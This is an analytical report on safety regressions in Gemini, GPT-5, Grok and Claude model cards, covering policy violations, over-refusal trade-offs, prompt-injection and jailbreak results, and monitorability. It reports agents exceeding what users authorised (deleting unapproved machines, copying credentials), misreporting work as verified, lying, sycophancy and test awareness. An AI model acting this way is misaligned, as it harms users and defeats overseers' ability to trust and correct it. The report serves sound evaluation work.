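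Artificial Analysis has partly adopted the reform that OpenAI's researchers asked for. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists AA-Omniscience, which penalises guessing, as one of the nine tests that make up its main ranking. But GPT-6.2 Astra ranked above Gemini 4 Carbon overall, even though it guessed more than five times as often on questions it could not answer correctly.

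## Gemini 2.5 Flash, more policy violations and more instruction following

OpenAI attributed o3's hallucinations to the model making more claims overall, both true and false. Google gave a related explanation for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, low-cost model released in preview on 17 April 2025. In Google's own tests, the new model broke the company's content policies more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash and followed instructions much better. Google said that most of the extra violations were false alarms or minor, and that its newer models were more willing to answer prompts that older ones may have wrongly refused. The published numbers are too limited to show whether the model got better or worse overall, but they support some firmer conclusions than the headlines did.

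### The tests and their results

Google's safety policies for Gemini cover six kinds of content: child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Three automated tests measure how often a model's answers break these policies, one with text prompts, one in several languages and one with images. Two more tests measure the tone of the model's refusals and how well it follows instructions while remaining safe.

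The table gives the changes from Gemini 2.0 Flash in percentage points. An increase is worse in the first three rows and better in the last two.

| Test | April preview | June general release |
|---|---|---|
| Text violations | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Multilingual violations | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Image-to-text violations | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Tone | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Instruction following | +30.1 | +33.5 |

News coverage focused on the April figures. *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, reported "4.1% more unsafe text" and 9.6% more unsafe image captions. It also noted that Google planned to open Gemini to children under 13, with parental controls. The entry's wording understates the change because Google's figures are percentage points. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had violated the policy on 10% of prompts, for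 example, a rise of 4.1 points would be a 41% increase in violations.

Google's June release did worse than the preview on all three policy tests. Its text violations rose by 8.7 points, more than double the preview's increase, and its multilingual score was slightly worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash's, whereas the preview's had been slightly better. Anyone who relied on the preview's April figures would have underestimated the violations in the model that most people went on to use.

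The last stage of development also looks like a poor tradeoff. In the preview, instruction following rose by 30.1 points and text violations by 4.1. Between the preview and the general release, instruction following rose by another 3.4 points and text violations by another 4.6. This comparison is a little uncertain because the preview's scores in the June card match those reported in April, so Google may have carried them over from an earlier version of its tests.

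Google published the changes in violation rates but not the rates themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rates can't have been below zero, so the June version must have violated policy on at least 8.7% of the text prompts and 12.9% of the image prompts. The true rates could be much higher. Google doesn't say how hard the prompts are, so these minimums don't show how often ordinary users saw a violation.

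Google also does not say how many prompts it used. That normally makes it impossible to rule out chance, but it matters little here because the changes are large. With about 255 prompts per model, a rise of 8.7 points would be statistically significant whatever the starting rate, and a company of Google's size almost certainly used more. The multilingual change of 1.55 points, however, could easily be noise.

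The June version also did worse on factual questions. It answered 26.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 29.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29.7% for the preview. Google reports only the share of correct answers, so it's unclear whether the model declined more questions or made up more answers.

### Google's explanation

Google had people review the answers that its automated tests had flagged. The reviewers concluded that these answers were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or "not egregious". The second group came mainly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction. For example, a novelist might ask for a speech by a bigoted politician of the 1930s. An automated grader may flag hateful sentences in that speech, though few readers would think the novelist had done anything wrong.

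False positives can explain a rise in violations even if the grader makes the same mistakes with both models, because a model that refuses less gives the grader more answers to flag wrongly. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 10% of all answers to harmless but alarming prompts. A model that refuses 60% of those prompts gets a false violation rate of 4%. One that refuses 10% gets 9%, so it looks five points worse without having written anything harmful. Google's explanation is therefore plausible for a model that had become much more willing to answer.

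Google did not publish how many of the extra flagged answers were false positives and how many were minor violations. The true rise in text violations was under one point if nine tenths of the extra flagged text answers were false positives, and nearly eight if one tenth were. Even minor violations break Google's own policies, and Google coloured these rows red in its table to mark them as regressions.

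Google's defence also relies on separate tests it calls assurance evaluations. Evaluators outside the model's development team run these tests and withhold the prompts from that team, so the developers can't train the model to pass. They found that Gemini 2.5 Flash performed similarly to Gemini 2.0 Flash on content policies, including child safety. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body, reviewed these results and made the release decision. Worse results on the other tests apparently could not block a release.

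The assurance tests' hidden prompts are a strength, and the child safety finding is directly relevant to concerns about young users. But Google gives no figures for these tests and doesn't say how close two models must be to count as similar. A test with 500 prompts can miss a decline of two or three points, as the earlier example showed, but it should detect one of 8.7 points. So either the automated tests greatly overstated the rise in violations, or the assurance tests covered different prompts on which the models were similar. Google could have settled this by publishing both sets of rates.

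Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Flash described tone as the main safety limitation, since the model could still come across as "preachy". That is an odd choice, because the same card showed violations rising on all three policy tests and tone improving by 12.7 points. It suggests that Google saw lecturing and excessive refusals as the larger problem and accepted some extra violations while correcting it.

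### What outsiders could check

Google offered Gemini 2.0 Flash and the 2.5 Flash preview through the same API, so anyone could give both models the same prompts and compare the answers. But outsiders could not repeat Google's tests or check its claim that most violations were harmless, because the prompts, the grader and the flagged answers are private.

An AI governance expert, Bankston, had already criticised the lack of detail in the card for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025. He told Fortune that the card's lateness and missing results, including details of tests in which people try to provoke dangerous answers, suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before release. He said another possible explanation was that Google now published results only once a model was available to all users.

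Independent projects measure one part of what changed, models' willingness to answer. *SpeechMap update* describes SpeechMap as an open research project that tests how models respond to requests to write contentious speech and publishes all its data. *Debuting SpeechMap Index & Lab Leaderboard* explains that the project was founded out of concern that a model which refuses satire, protest or criticism of certain governments limits what people can say with its help. A high score therefore means few refusals, which is good or bad depending on the request.

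Turning reasoning on or off can change how often a model refuses. On SpeechMap, Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% with reasoning on, but refused far more often and scored 62.6% with reasoning off. Developers can also turn reasoning on or off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google doesn't specify which setting it used for the safety rows. Without that information, the comparison with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does not reason before answering, is hard to interpret.

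The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, tested chatbots from eight companies with more than 500 prompts on sensitive political and social issues and reviewed the companies' terms of service and transparency reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked fourth for openness, behind Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The ranking did not include Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it does not show whether the newer model refused less than its predecessor.

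*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research group FAR.AI, is the outside test that comes closest to measuring harm. It records how often a model tries to persuade someone of a harmful or extreme position when asked. In August 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus all did so almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. The rates were lower on plainly harmful topics, but even the lowest was about a quarter. A few months later, the researchers tested the next generation and found that GPT and Claude had improved, with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 close to zero on plainly harmful topics, but that Gemini had got worse. The Gemini result is for 3 Pro, not 2.5 Flash, but Google's figures for 2.5 Flash should have been checked the same way, by running one test on old and new models.

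### The trade-off between violations and refusals

Refusing too much also does harm. In May 2025, software developer Jack Darcy was building a platform for victims of sexual violence to record their experiences and turn them into structured reports for legal use. According to Techzine, a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro began blocking this material, even where developers had set Google's controls to allow it.

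A model can produce more violations because it has become worse at recognising harmful prompts, or because it has become more likely to answer in general. These two invented models should both refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones that look alarming.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 95% | 90% |
| Harmful prompts answered (violations) | 5% | 10% |
| Harmless borderline prompts refused | 20% | 5% |
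| Separation between the two kinds | 2.49 | 2.93 |

The last row comes from signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say yes. Imagine that the model gives each prompt a level of suspicion and refuses when the level passes a threshold. The levels for harmless prompts form a bell curve around a low average, and those for harmful prompts form one of the same width around a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

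d = z(H) − z(F)

where *H* is the share of harmful prompts refused, *F* is the share of harmless ones refused, and *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For model A this is 1.645 − (−0.842) = 2.49, and for model B it is 1.282 − (−1.645) = 2.93.

Model B violates the policy twice as often as model A, but it is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its extra violations come from a looser refusal threshold. If its developer tightened the threshold until B refused 95% of harmful prompts, as A does, B would refuse 10% of harmless prompts, half of A's rate. B is therefore the better model to start from, but its developer chose a threshold that allows violations on 10% of harmful prompts when it could have chosen one that allows 5%.

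If model A's developer changed only its threshold, loosening it until the model refused 90% of harmful prompts, the model would still refuse about 11% of harmless ones. A successor with the same 10% violation rate is better than A at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones only if it refuses fewer harmless prompts than that. If it refused 15%, its separation would be 2.32, and it would be both more permissive than A and worse at telling the prompts apart.

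The right refusal threshold depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad the violations are. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 alarming-looking prompts are really harmful. Model A answers 50 of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 19,800 of the others. Model B answers 100 and wrongly refuses 4,950. B commits 50 more violations but answers 14,850 more legitimate requests, so A is the better choice only if one violation does more harm than about 300 unjustified refusals. A racy scene in a historical novel seems to do less harm than that, and instructions that could get someone killed seem to do more, so it matters what Google's "not egregious" violations were.

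To tell whether Gemini 2.5 Flash resembled model B, a reader would need the old and new models' violation rates on harmful prompts and unjustified refusal rates on harmless ones, all from the same round of testing. Google published none of these four numbers. The 33.5-point gain in instruction following can't replace them, because it mixes ordinary obedience with safe behaviour and doesn't isolate harmless requests that the model used to refuse.

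Publishing only the changes in both rates would not be enough either, because the significance of a change depends on the starting rates. Suppose Gemini 2.0 Flash had wrongly refused 20% of harmless prompts. If its violation rate had been 1%, a rise of 8.7 points would be a serious loss, and the new model would have to cut unjustified refusals to about 3% to tell harmful and harmless prompts apart as well as the old one. If the violation rate had been 30%, cutting them to 14% would be enough.

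Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025) gives some indirect evidence, because it reports unjustified refusals in place of instruction following. Gemini 3 Flash refused 10.4 points fewer harmless borderline prompts than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the older model must have refused at least 10.4% of them. Gemini 3 Flash also had fewer text and image violations. Gemini 2.5 Flash had become more permissive than its predecessor while still refusing many harmless requests, and within eight months Google had a model with both fewer violations and fewer unjustified refusals. Making a model less preachy therefore did not require the extra violations of 2025.

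### The later Gemini cards

Google has kept roughly the same rows since then, so readers can compare its measurements with its summaries of the results. The figures are changes in percentage points from the predecessor named in the second column. Lower is better in every column except tone.

| Model | Compared with | Text | Multilingual | Image | Tone | Unjustified refusals | Google's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
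| 3 Flash (Dec 2025) | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 | Outperforms on safety and tone |
| 3.1 Pro (Feb 2026) | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | +0.02 | −0.08 | Outperforms on safety and tone |
| 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 | Outperforms on safety and tone |
| 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 | Outperforms on safety, slight regressions in tone |
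| 3.7 Flash (Aug 2026) | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 | Performs similarly on safety and tone |
| 3.8 Flash (Sept 2026) | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 | Similar overall, but non-English safety "regressed slightly" |

Across the six cards, violations fell on nine of the eighteen policy rows, rose on five and stayed the same on four, which is a better record than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Four of the six models still did worse than their predecessors on at least one policy test. The summaries in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) are fair on the policy tests, since no policy row got worse in either card and most improved.

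Google's summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro is the hardest to defend. Google wrote that the model "outperforms" Gemini 3 Pro on safety, although text and multilingual violations had both risen slightly. The claim holds for the plain average of the three policy rows, but that improved by only 0.04 points, which is too small to be meaningful. If both models broke policy on 1% of prompts, Google would need about 76,000 prompts per model to tell even a 0.1-point change from chance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, called the everyday safety numbers "a wash", which is more accurate.

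Google also describes gains and losses differently. It wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor when tone improved by 0.02 points, but that Gemini 3.7 Flash performed similarly when text violations rose by 1.17 points. In July, when multilingual violations fell by 5.45 points, Google wrote that Gemini 3.6 Flash outperformed Gemini 3.5 Flash. In September, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) described a rise of 5.4 points as a slight regression.

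The rise in Gemini 3.8 Flash almost exactly cancels the earlier improvement. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the Gemini 3.6 Flash card to 21 July and the Gemini 3.8 Flash card to 2 September, so people who use Gemini in languages other than English may have had the improvement for only six weeks. The two tests may also have differed, since Google revises its tests between cards. Either way, people writing in those languages had reason to prefer the older model. Google DeepMind reports that people testing the newer model by hand found "similar or improved" safety, but it does not say which languages they used.

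Whether these models meet the standard of being worse on nothing that matters depends on the tolerance. If a rise of one point on any policy test is acceptable, Gemini 3.7 Flash fails narrowly and 3.8 Flash fails clearly. With a tolerance of two points, only 3.8 Flash fails. Google has not published a tolerance for these tests. It says that every model from Gemini 3 Flash on met the launch thresholds for child safety, but it doesn't say what the thresholds are.

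After the large improvement in Gemini 3 Flash, unjustified refusals rose in each of the next four Flash models, by 0.8, 0.25, 0.84 and 1.1 points. Google describes refusals as low in each model card, but these small rises add up to about three points in under four months. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.6 Flash was trained to refuse fewer beneficial requests, but Google also strengthened its safeguards against weapons and cyberattack requests, which may have blocked some harmless prompts. In the first two of the four models, refusals rose while violations fell, which a tighter refusal threshold alone could explain. It can't explain the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which refused more harmless prompts and also broke policy more often in other languages.

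The image column shows how much the tests may have changed. Four exact zeros in a row would be unlikely if models still broke the policy on a tenth of the images, so they probably now commit almost no violations on this test. If that was already true of Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 2.3 points better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, then the older model's violation rate in December was only a little over 2%. In June it had been at least 12.9%. Either Google had changed Gemini 2.5 Flash or, more likely, it had changed the test so much that the two rates are barely comparable.

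The same reassurance appears word for word in every card in the table: manual review found the losses to be overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. This includes the cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash, where no policy row got worse, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, where one got much worse. Google at least described the requests behind the violations for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it gives no languages, policy categories or examples for the 5.4-point rise in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

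For severe risks, Google relies on earlier test results when it considers a new model no more capable than one it has already tested. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro's tests for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro's for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's for 3.8 Flash. This is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, where a weaker model should pose less risk, but it doesn't show whether the weaker model behaves as well as the stronger one.

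The tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash also raise a doubt about the policy scores. Google DeepMind reported that the model was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at situational awareness, which includes noticing its own circumstances. It could tell when it was in a testing environment, but it could not get around the test's restrictions. Google does not say whether this awareness affected the model's answers in the content tests.

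Google published much more on severe risks with its next generation of models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It is organised by type of danger, with chapters on weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, so its results don't continue the rows in the table above. It also covers testing by independent groups, whether the model recognised evaluations or underperformed on purpose, and cheating and overreach when it acts as an agent. Bankston had complained in 2025 that results of this kind were missing from the Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

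## Regressions reported in releases since mid-2025

Regressions like those of Gemini 2.5 Flash are common. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all published worse safety results for new models between August 2025 and September 2026, usually alongside improvements. Many of the declines are small, and some disappeared when the developer reran the test, but a few are large. The best-supported regressions, which appear in several kinds of test, involve AI agents doing more than their users asked.

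### Content tests in the GPT-5 series

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 in a fast version, Instant, and a reasoning version, Thinking. It compared GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking on 13 categories of its Production Benchmarks, scoring each model by its share of acceptable answers. The new model scored lower in ten categories, higher in two and the same in one. The table below shows six of the 13 categories.

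| Category | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.815 | 0.747 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.953 | 0.901 |
| Hate | 0.883 | 0.839 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.979 | 0.950 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.812 | 0.785 |
| Mental health | 0.466 | 0.684 |

OpenAI called the two models comparable overall but acknowledged "light regressions" on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content. It released the model and said it was working on these categories.

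OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so any single drop could be noise, but ten drops are hard to explain that way. If the models were equally safe, each score would be as likely to rise as to fall, and ten or more of the 12 scores that changed would fall only about 2% of the time. The unweighted average of the 13 scores fell by only 0.2 points because the 22-point gain on mental health offset nearly all the losses. Whether GPT-5.1 Thinking was a regression overall therefore depends almost entirely on the weight given to mental health.

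GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October version of GPT-5 Instant in offline tests for emotional reliance, meaning answers that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Its score fell from 0.986 to 0.945, so the share of unacceptable answers rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. Early live A/B results also suggested a decline, with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking got worse offline too, but its live results improved, with high confidence.

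The Thinking model's better live result and its offline decline can both be right. OpenAI's offline conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from older models, so they are close to a worst case. A model could do better with most users and worse with the few whose conversations have already gone wrong. Those users are the ones the test is meant to protect, so the live result doesn't cancel the offline decline.

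A month later GPT-5.2 Thinking more than recovered the losses. It beat GPT-5.1 Thinking in ten of 11 categories and tied in the other, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than its predecessor in several categories, falling from 0.836 to 0.770 on harassment and from 0.897 to 0.802 on hate. Its share of unacceptable answers about hate nearly doubled. OpenAI's commentary mentioned neither drop and described the new models as generally on par with the old ones or better.

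GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878 on OpenAI's version of StrongReject, a test that wraps harmful requests in known jailbreaks, down from 0.976. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to its grader. It said the rest appeared to be a real regression on some requests for help with illicit acts, which it would investigate for future updates.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. It had designed the model to refuse less, because the previous one sometimes answered in ways that felt "overly cautious or preachy", VentureBeat reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that scores fell from 0.926 to 0.866 on disallowed sexual content and from 0.923 to 0.895 on self-harm. The model also scored 10.1% lower than its predecessor on a health benchmark's criteria for handling medical emergencies. OpenAI relied on filters in ChatGPT to catch the sexual content. For self-harm, it said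 that A/B tests had shown no increase in undesirable answers and that it would look into why the offline and live results differed.

GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, got worse again on sexual content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes scores for four successive versions.

| Category | 5.1 Instant | 5.2 Instant | 5.3 Instant | 5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703 |
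| Sexual content | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.810 |

OpenAI checked the last step with an exact McNemar test, which ignores the prompts on which the two models did equally well and tests whether one model did better on the rest more often than chance would explain. The drops on gore and sexual content were statistically significant, but the drop on sexual content involving minors was not.

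But the scores in the bottom row fell at every step, and the share of unacceptable answers rose from 7.6% to 19.0% over three releases. Comparing a model only with its direct predecessor can miss this kind of gradual decline, and OpenAI's significance test covered only the last step. The Thinking models' scores did not decline this way.

These scores are for the model without ChatGPT's filters. OpenAI said it used a filter to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users and applied further protections to accounts it believed belonged to people under 18. ChatGPT's safety may therefore have declined less than the model's, or not at all, but OpenAI did not publish scores with the filters on.

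### Scores that changed on a second measurement

Readers can also check the March card against the May card, because OpenAI compared GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant in both. These are the changes from the older model to the newer one, in percentage points.

| Category | March 2026 card | May 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | −6.0 | −8.3 |
| Self-harm | −2.8 | −5.2 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | −3.9 | −3.4 |
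| Non-violent illicit behaviour | +8.9 | −2.0 |
| Graphic violence (later "gore") | −7.1 | +10.1 |

In March, OpenAI treated the declines on sexual content and self-harm as real and said those on graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour had low statistical significance. In May, the declines on sexual content and self-harm persisted, and graphic violence showed a large gain instead of a decline. OpenAI's judgement was mostly right, although the decline on violent illicit behaviour recurred at about the same size.

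The scores for GPT-5.5, the reasoning model that replaced GPT-5.4 Thinking in April 2026, changed even more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 96.3% of prompt injection attacks hidden in connected services such as email, compared with 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, and OpenAI published the figures without comment. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the analysis inadequate for a problem that matters in practice.

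OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes new scores for GPT-5.5.

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 in April | GPT-5.5 in July | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in connectors | 0.998 | 0.963 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mental health, simulated users | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.820 | 0.991 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated users | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.915 | 0.953 |
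| Self-harm, simulated users | 0.977 | 0.937 | 0.868 | 0.856 |

By July, the regression on prompt injection was gone, and a much larger one on mental health had appeared. OpenAI says its figures for older models come from recent snapshots, so GPT-5.5 may have changed after launch. The test may also have changed. GPT-5.4 Thinking has the same scores in both cards, which suggests that OpenAI re-ran only GPT-5.5 and copied the older figures.

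How much GPT-5.6 Sol improved or regressed depends on the baseline. On mental health, it scored 17 points higher than the July figure for GPT-5.5 but only one point higher than the April figure. On self-harm, it scored one point lower than the July figure, eight lower than the April figure and 12 lower than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI described the new models as similar to their predecessors on disallowed content except for gore. On gore, Sol scored 0.708, compared with 0.800 for GPT-5.5, and the smaller Terra and Luna scored about 0.6.

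Jailbreak results are harder to check. OpenAI replaced its StrongReject test with conversations in which the attacker adapts and escalates over many turns, and published GPT-5.5's results only as a graph. Mowshowitz read the graph as a slight regression from GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI acknowledged a regression between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant on a test of this kind, but called the results "directional rather than definitive". It gave the plausible reason that at high attack budgets a single mistake by either the model or the grader counts as a failure, which makes the scores noisy. After six hours of expert work, the UK AI Security Institute found a way to break GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards for every harmful request it tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration error kept the institute from verifying the final version.

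### Honesty and obedience in GPT-5.2 and the Grok series

Google linked a rise in violations by Gemini 2.5 Flash to better instruction following. OpenAI offered a similar explanation for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which became more honest in everyday use but less honest in some special cases. In live A/B traffic, the share of answers that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, which OpenAI counts as deceptive, fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

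OpenAI also removed the charts from a set of chart questions and measured how often the models answered anyway. When the answer had to be in a strict format, such as a bare integer, GPT-5.1 Thinking invented one 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 88.8%. With looser formats, the rate rose from 34.1% to 54%. OpenAI explained that GPT-5.2 Thinking had put the format instruction ahead of admitting that it could not see the image. That accounts for the gap between its strict and loose results, but not for the 20-point rise with looser formats.

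On programming tasks designed to be impossible, the rate of deception rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. OpenAI traced part of this to cases where the task did not match the code the model was given and the model tried to write the missing program from scratch, which it called "arguably benign" because the model was making an honest attempt.

xAI's Grok 4.1 regressed more plainly. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, compares it with Grok 4 on two tests of this kind. MASK, a set of 1,000 questions, puts a model in a situation that rewards lying, asks about the same fact in a neutral setting, and counts a lie if the two answers conflict. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions and Grok 4.1 on 49%, or 46% when it answered without reasoning first. The six-point rise is statistically significant with 1,000 questions, and the three-point rise is not.

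In the sycophancy test, a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen (it is hydrogen). Grok 4 accepted the wrong answer 7% of the time, while Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time with reasoning and 23% without it.

xAI wrote in the same card that training the model to be honest and less sycophantic reduces both problems. That could be true if Grok 4.1 would have been even worse without the training. But it tells a user nothing about whether to switch from Grok 4, and xAI did not discuss the rise.

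xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, adds a later model and an automated audit of all three. The table combines its figures with those for Grok 4.1. They are rates of bad behaviour, so lower is better.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Sycophancy (user suggests a wrong answer) | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Validating a user's delusions | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
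| Helping with misuse in chat | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Helping with misuse when the system prompt encourages it | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Carrying out malicious agent tasks (AgentHarm) | not given | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Falling for prompt injection (AgentDojo) | not given | 0.05 | 0.33 |

The audit found that Grok 4.1 was also worse than Grok 4 at resisting misuse and delusions, which confirms that it was a regression. xAI's users learned this five months after the release. Grok 4.20 then fixed these problems, but xAI's table compared its lying and sycophancy results only with Grok 4's, leaving out Grok 4.1's worse results. The MASK figures may not be fully comparable, because xAI used a modified version of the test in April.

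Scores in the last three rows got worse. xAI attributed the first decline to the model's better compliance with system prompts, including bad ones. The April card gives no earlier scores for AgentHarm and AgentDojo, and xAI repeated almost word for word its November comment that safety training greatly improves the model's robustness. Readers have to find the older card to see that the success rate of prompt injections rose from 5% to 33%. Scores from different cards may not be comparable, but AgentHarm and AgentDojo are both named benchmarks from outside xAI, and only a drastic change in the test setup would explain a gap that wide. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20, with its safeguards, posed no significantly greater risk than earlier generations.

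In August 2026 xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) compared that model directly with Grok 4.5. Lower is again better.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from xAI's own collection | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Jailbreaks from StrongReject | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Plain harmful requests | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Self-harm conversations | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Lying under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Hallucination | 0.98% | 1.7% |
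| Sycophancy | 0.01% | 0.04% |

Sycophancy quadrupled and lying nearly tripled, but the absolute changes are small. If the sycophancy test had about 10,000 questions, the rise from 0.01% was from one bad answer to four, which could easily be chance. The jailbreak rows are more informative. xAI keeps adding newly discovered attacks to its own collection and patches what gets through, so Grok 4.6 may have improved mainly against attacks that xAI already knew.

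The lying rate fell from 27% for Grok 4.20 to under 2%, partly because xAI had stopped counting obvious role-play as lying. Five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, xAI also corrected its self-harm and lying results without giving the original figures.

### Agents that do more than users asked

When OpenAI tested its coding agents, GPT-5.5 misbehaved a little more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories, but almost all of the extra misbehaviour was of low severity. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored users' limits on code changes, and acted when the user had only asked a question. In these tests, each model continued the opening part of real sessions by OpenAI staff, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An AI monitor then graded any misbehaviour on a scale up to 4.

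GPT-5.6 Sol committed severity 3 actions, which a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's actual use. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it picked three others without asking, shut down their running processes and removed files, possibly including unsaved work. In another case, it copied stored login credentials between machines to keep a job running. It also wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not.

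OpenAI suspects that greater persistence is part of the cause, especially at the model's highest reasoning settings. It released GPT-5.6 because the absolute rates were low, advised users to supervise the agent on long tasks, and made the problem a major focus of its research. It reported the finding in the first of six points at the top of the card.

Outside tests also show regressions. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, intentional rule-breaking rose by more than noise could explain in only two cases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 and from Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.20. xAI's own AgentHarm score also doubled between those two Grok releases. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of cases, more than earlier models. These tests use different tasks and graders, so a flaw in one could not explain the whole pattern.

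Agents improved in some respects. GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 Thinking at avoiding accidental destruction of data (0.90 against 0.86). It also undid its own changes perfectly, without touching the user's, in 52% of cases, against 18% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored slightly lower on avoiding overwrites, down from 0.88 to 0.83. OpenAI had stopped adding cautionary prompts for this purpose and had trained the model to be cautious instead.

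Monitorability, which a company needs to catch such behaviour, also changed between versions. In one test, OpenAI gives the model a medical case that includes the patient's own guess at the diagnosis. GPT-5.5 became more likely to settle on the patient's guess while questioning it in its written reasoning and not citing it as evidence. OpenAI concluded that this was a genuine regression because the reasoning no longer reflected what had influenced the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on this test but worse on another, in which its tools fail or the task is impossible. In its reasoning, it often described the failure as temporary or planned to be open about it. It presented unverified work as complete only in the final answer, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss this.

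### Regressions in Claude system cards

Anthropic's system cards report regressions too, usually in the summary at the front. In an early example from August 2025, Opus 4.1 did slightly worse on some reward hacking tests. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 about as well aligned overall as its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but observed some increases in misaligned behaviour.

In June 2026 Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model, responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic said that changes to the system prompt of its own app, claude.ai, had largely dealt with the problem and that it would work on a fix in the training of future models. The prompt changes protect only people who use that app. Companies that build products on the model through the API write their own system prompts, so the problem may still occur in their products.

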